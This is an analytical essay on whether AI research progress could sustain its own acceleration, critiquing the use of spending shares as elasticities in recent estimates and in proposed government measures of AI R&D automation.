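The model describes a loop. Research improves algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable AI systems from the same chips, and more capable systems add to research effort. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a lab needs half as much computing power to train a model to a given standard. Let M be the capability of the models and F, as before, research effort. Progress accelerates by itself if:

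G × εFM × εMA > 1

G is the return to research, the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises if research effort is 1% higher. It allows for ideas becoming harder to find. εFM is the percentage rise in research effort from 1% more capable models, and εMA is the percentage rise in capability from 1% more efficient algorithms.

The product is the further percentage improvement in algorithms that a 1% improvement produces after one round of the loop. If it is 0.5, the first 1% leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and the extra gains shrink toward zero. If it is above 1, each round adds more than the last. The condition leaves out a slower loop, in which better models earn more revenue, which the lab spends on chips.

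### Spending shares as weights on input growth

Cunningham and colleagues measure G by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which is valid if algorithms have been improving at a steady rate. For the growth of research effort, they use the spending-weighted average of the growth of its inputs:

growth of research effort = compute share × growth of compute + staff share × growth of staff

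The 2026 estimate first uses spending shares as weights when averaging the growth of staff and experimental compute. It assumes that both triple every year, partly on the basis of Whitfill and Wu's headcount data, so the weighted average is also a tripling, whatever the weights are. Algorithmic efficiency triples every year in the calibration too, so G is 1. Mistaking a compute elasticity of 0.3 for one of 0.7 would therefore not change this result.

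The weights do matter if the inputs grow at different rates. Suppose research staff only double each year, which seems possible given how many of the labs' recent job openings were in sales. G is then 1.11 with OpenAI's adjusted compute share of 74%, and 1.14 if the true elasticity of compute is 0.66, as it would be with a staff wedge of 0.45. Under the commenter's guesses, the elasticity of compute is near 0.3 after the two elasticities are scaled to sum to 1, and G rises only to 1.35.

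Uncertainty about algorithmic progress has a larger effect. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for all stages of training. The tenfold figure would make G about 2.1.

They treat the computing power that runs AI researchers as a third input but leave it out of the growth figure because they don't know its share of spending. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running coding agents rose 100-fold in six months, and they take this to mean that research effort is now growing much faster. But if the agents' chips came from experiments, the two changes cancel out in the weighted average, because a chip costs the same in either use. Research effort grows faster only if the lab bought the agents' chips in addition to those it would have used anyway, or if a chip adds more research running an agent than running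 an experiment. In the latter case, the two uses have different wedges and the spending weights are wrong.

### The share spent on AI researchers

The second use of spending shares is in εFM, the response of research effort to better models. Cunningham and colleagues measure the amount of AI labor as K × M^γ, where K is the computing power that runs AI researchers and γ, the quality exponent, describes how far better models can substitute for more computing power. If the lab minimizes costs, 1% more AI labor raises research effort by SK percent, where SK is the share of research spending that pays for K. Models that are 1% more capable provide γ percent more AI labor, so:

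εFM = γ × SK

The values depend on how one measures capability. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and defines M so that each extra point multiplies it by about 2.7. On this scale, εMA is about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The estimate for γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, so one more point is equivalent to 16–35% more computing power for AI researchers. This range is rough because it comes from dividing one study's result by another's, and the two studies used different tasks and generations of models.

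With G equal to 1, the condition becomes:

SK > 1 / (6.5 × γ)

Cunningham and colleagues do not calculate what share of its research budget a lab must spend on running AI researchers for acceleration to be self-sustaining, but it can be calculated from their values. The share must be more than 51% if γ is 0.3. If γ is 0.15, the required share is 103%, which is impossible. The table gives the strength of the loop for other combinations, with values above 1 meaning self-sustaining acceleration.

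| Share of research spending on AI researchers | γ = 0.15 | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 75% | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.46 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 1.30 | 1.95 |

Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this share, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough guess. In mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organization used more than $600 of AI inference a day at customer prices, and the member at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If usage follows a lognormal distribution, as skewed data often does, the average was about $3,800 a day, or $950,000 over 250 working days. If a researcher costs $2 million a year and research compute, including agents, costs another $6 million per researcher, in line with OpenAI's adjusted compute share, agents account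 for about 12% of research spending. Their share falls to 5% if running them costs OpenAI 40% of the customer price. The loop's strength would be between 0.05 and 0.23. OpenAI probably had more compute per researcher in 2026 than this assumes, which would make the agents' share smaller.

Agents account for a much larger share of working time. OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. On the assumptions above, a day of agent work costs about $1,200 at customer prices, and a researcher's day costs $8,000. If OpenAI minimizes costs, an extra day of agent work adds about 15% as much research as an extra day of human work.

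An error in this share changes the forecast almost in proportion. Suppose a lab records 10% of its research spending on agents. If a slow rollout limits their use so that an extra dollar spent on agents would buy two dollars' worth of research, the true elasticity is 0.18, and with a γ of 0.3 the loop's strength is 0.35 instead of 0.20. If instead researchers pay nothing for agents and use them until the last dollar buys only 50 cents' worth of research, the elasticity is 0.05 and the strength is 0.10.

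There is some evidence that returns to agent spending fall quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars, while spending on people kept producing gains. This was a single agent run on one task, so it is weak evidence of how agents perform across a whole lab. But if researchers run their agents well past the point where gains level off, the agents' spending share will greatly overstate their elasticity.

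### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues also compare the condition with evidence from employees. With G equal to 1 and εMA equal to 6.5, εFM must exceed about 0.15, so one more point on the capabilities index must raise research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching between them made its research 15% more productive. (This 15% has nothing to do with the low estimate of 0.15 for γ.)

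The estimate of the actual effect starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold productivity gain in 2026. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely too high.

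This comparison doesn't fully avoid spending shares. A fourfold gain in employees' productivity is a fourfold gain in research effort only if research depends on labor alone. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that research output rises less than fourfold, but they don't adjust the 9%. A staff elasticity of 0.30 would lower it to 2.6% per point, and the commenter's 0.58 would lower it to 5%.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the fourfold figure and gives another way to make this adjustment. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed. If that means a 40-fold gain, the implied elasticity of labor is 0.19. Redwood Research considers that much too pessimistic and guesses that a fivefold speedup of labor would be enough, which implies an elasticity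 of 0.43. With these two elasticities, the fourfold gain would correspond to between 1.6% and 3.7% of research effort per point.

All of these figures are below the 15% threshold, so the adjustment strengthens the conclusion that progress was not sustaining its own acceleration, at least if G is 1. If algorithms instead improve tenfold a year and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, which only the unadjusted 9% exceeds. The conclusion could therefore depend on the elasticity of staff.

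The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If employees' productivity doubled over the last four points, which would be half of the fourfold gain in proportional terms, it rose by about 19% per point. With a staff elasticity of 0.30, that is still only 5% more research effort per point.

METR (2026), a July note by two of the paper's authors, describes the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and names the effect of better models on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship. The gap between the two ways of estimating εFM supports this assessment. For the spending formula to produce the unadjusted 9%, a lab would need to spend 29–58% of its research budget on AI researchers, far more than the rough estimate of 5–12% for OpenAI.

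### What spending reveals about a lab's beliefs

Labs may not fully minimize costs. Cunningham and colleagues respond that spending shares would still reflect the lab's own beliefs about marginal products, and so provide a "revealed-preference bound" on the elasticities. On this view, a lab that spends three times as much on compute as on staff must think the compute is worth it.

However, a forecaster can work back from spending to beliefs only by knowing what else influenced the purchases. Let s be the compute share and k the ratio (1 + tL) / (1 + tC), where tL and tC are the staff and compute wedges, now measured by what the lab believes each input adds. Then:

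compute elasticity the lab believes in = s / [s + (1 − s) × k]

If k is 1, the lab believes the elasticity equals the share. But k can be any positive number, and as it rises from zero, the implied elasticity falls from 1 toward 0. The same budget is therefore compatible with a belief in any elasticity between 0 and 1. A numerical bound exists only if something limits k. The table shows the bounds for OpenAI's adjusted compute share of 74%, with the last column assuming constant elasticities.

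| Limits on k | Compute elasticity | Staff elasticity | Effect of ten times the research labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.25 | 0.69–0.78 | 0.22–0.31 | 1.7- to 2.0-fold |
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.59–0.85 | 0.15–0.41 | 1.4- to 2.6-fold |
| 0.2 to 5 | 0.36–0.93 | 0.07–0.64 | 1.2- to 4.3-fold |
| None | 0–1 | 0–1 | 1- to 10-fold |

Knowing which wedge is larger gives a one-sided bound on the elasticity of compute. If OpenAI believed that another researcher was worth more than the recorded cost and that another chip was worth no more than its price, its beliefs implied an elasticity of at most 0.74. A forecaster would need evidence from hiring and compute contracts to justify even this bound.

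The beliefs may also be out of date. Anthropic bought much of its 2026 compute 12 to 18 months earlier, so its spending partly reflects what it expected then. Spending on coding agents may reflect the beliefs of individual researchers, who decide how many agents to run and may not pay for them.

OpenAI's recent safety restrictions show that a lab can change how it uses compute without changing how much it thinks compute is worth. In August 2026, OpenAI required researchers to run its Astra model in more secure environments. The following week, the number of chips running reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. Total chip use in these workloads barely changed, and the compute share would barely change either. But if researchers had previously chosen the most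 useful experiments, the replacement experiments were probably worth less, so the value of the last chip fell.

Even if a lab's beliefs were known exactly, only a direct measurement, such as a randomized experiment, could show whether they were correct.

### Recalculating the two-thirds estimate

Errors in the compute share have a larger effect on a calculation by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that Epoch AI published in 2025. They estimated how much a growing population of AI researchers would speed up software progress if the stock of chips stayed the same. Whitfill also co-wrote the 2026 paper, and both calculations equate spending shares with elasticities, so agreement between them would not be independent evidence for that assumption.

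Ho and Whitfill put the growth of OpenAI's compute at 1.3 a year and of its staff at 0.85, in natural logarithms, so each year compute grows about 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. For software efficiency they used 1.1, which means it triples each year. They put OpenAI's compute share between 0.59 and 0.75 and used the average, 0.67, as the elasticity of compute. Research effort then grows at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15 a year, and the return to research is 1.1 / 1.15, or 0.96.

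This return applies when compute and staff grow together. If only research labor grows, the return must be multiplied by the labor elasticity of 0.33, which reduces it to 0.32. Progress can sustain itself only if the result is above 1. If the elasticities were instead 0.30 for compute and 0.70 for labor, research effort would have grown at only 0.99 a year, and the return would rise to 1.12. Multiplying that by 0.70 gives 0.78, which is about two and a half times the earlier figure but still below 1.

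Ho and Whitfill also made estimates from the number of researchers or papers in three areas of AI. Chan and colleagues report central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for these estimates. The table shows both ends of that range after the same correction for fixed compute.

| Elasticity of compute | Return from OpenAI's inputs, compute fixed | Return of 1.2, compute fixed | Return of 1.9, compute fixed |
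|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 1.33 |

In the third row, the staff wedge is 0.45, which is plausible for a lab that hires quickly, and every estimate stays below 1. The highest central estimate rises above 1 once the elasticity of compute falls below about 0.47. If compute's recorded share is 0.67, an elasticity of 0.47 would require the value of a researcher relative to a chip to be about 2.3 times the ratio of their recorded prices. An elasticity of 0.30 would require it to be about 4.7 times that ratio.

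Chan and colleagues use the same estimates to illustrate how fast an intelligence explosion might be. They calculate that the pace of progress could increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, assuming neither compute nor data limits it. With their average parameters, progress accelerates only if the elasticity of research labor is above 0.72. At 0.70, it would slow very slightly over time, and at 0.33 it would slow considerably. Acceleration therefore requires an elasticity of compute below 0.28, while compute's adjusted share of the labs' spending is between 0.72 and 0.75.

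All of these calculations assume constant elasticities. If chips and researchers are poor substitutes, the elasticity of compute would rise as AI researchers multiplied, and would soon exceed 0.30 even in a lab that started there.

### Compute's share as a sign of automation

Governments may soon collect spending shares for a different purpose. In March 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposed using compute's percentage of all research and development spending as a sign of automation, and suggested that governments could collect the figures confidentially. Chan and colleagues similarly want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor.

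A new compute contract could raise the March measure without any automation. Suppose a company spends $60 million on compute, $25 million on staff and $15 million on everything else, so the measure is 60%. If its next compute contract costs 50% more for the same chips, compute spending rises to $90 million and the measure rises to 69%, although the same people are running the same experiments. The measure would rise by the same amount if the company instead bought 50% more chips at the old price and used them all for larger training runs.

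A hiring freeze can have a similar effect. Suppose the same company plans to double all its spending next year, but a dispute over its office lease prevents it from hiring. It spends $120 million on compute, $25 million on staff and $30 million on everything else. The measure is again 69%, even though AI systems do no more of the work than before.

Automation can also increase without changing the measure. If a rival's offers force the company to raise pay by half, its staff costs rise to $37.5 million. The company could then spend almost $19 million more on computing power for AI researchers, and compute would still be 60% of the total.

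The March proposal acknowledges some of this ambiguity, listing larger training runs, changes in compute prices and wasteful use of compute as other reasons for a rise. It suggests combining the measure with data on how companies use their chips. This would help in the first two examples, because the fraction of chips running AI researchers would not have risen with the compute bill. It would help less if agents became more efficient, since they could take over more of the research with a smaller fraction of the chips.

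Headcount is also a poor check on its own. It can fall because funding runs out, and it can rise during automation if people become more valuable for the tasks AI systems still can't do. To tell a hiring freeze from automation, a regulator would need to know how many research positions the company wanted to fill, and whether it still wanted to fill them after its researchers started using agents.
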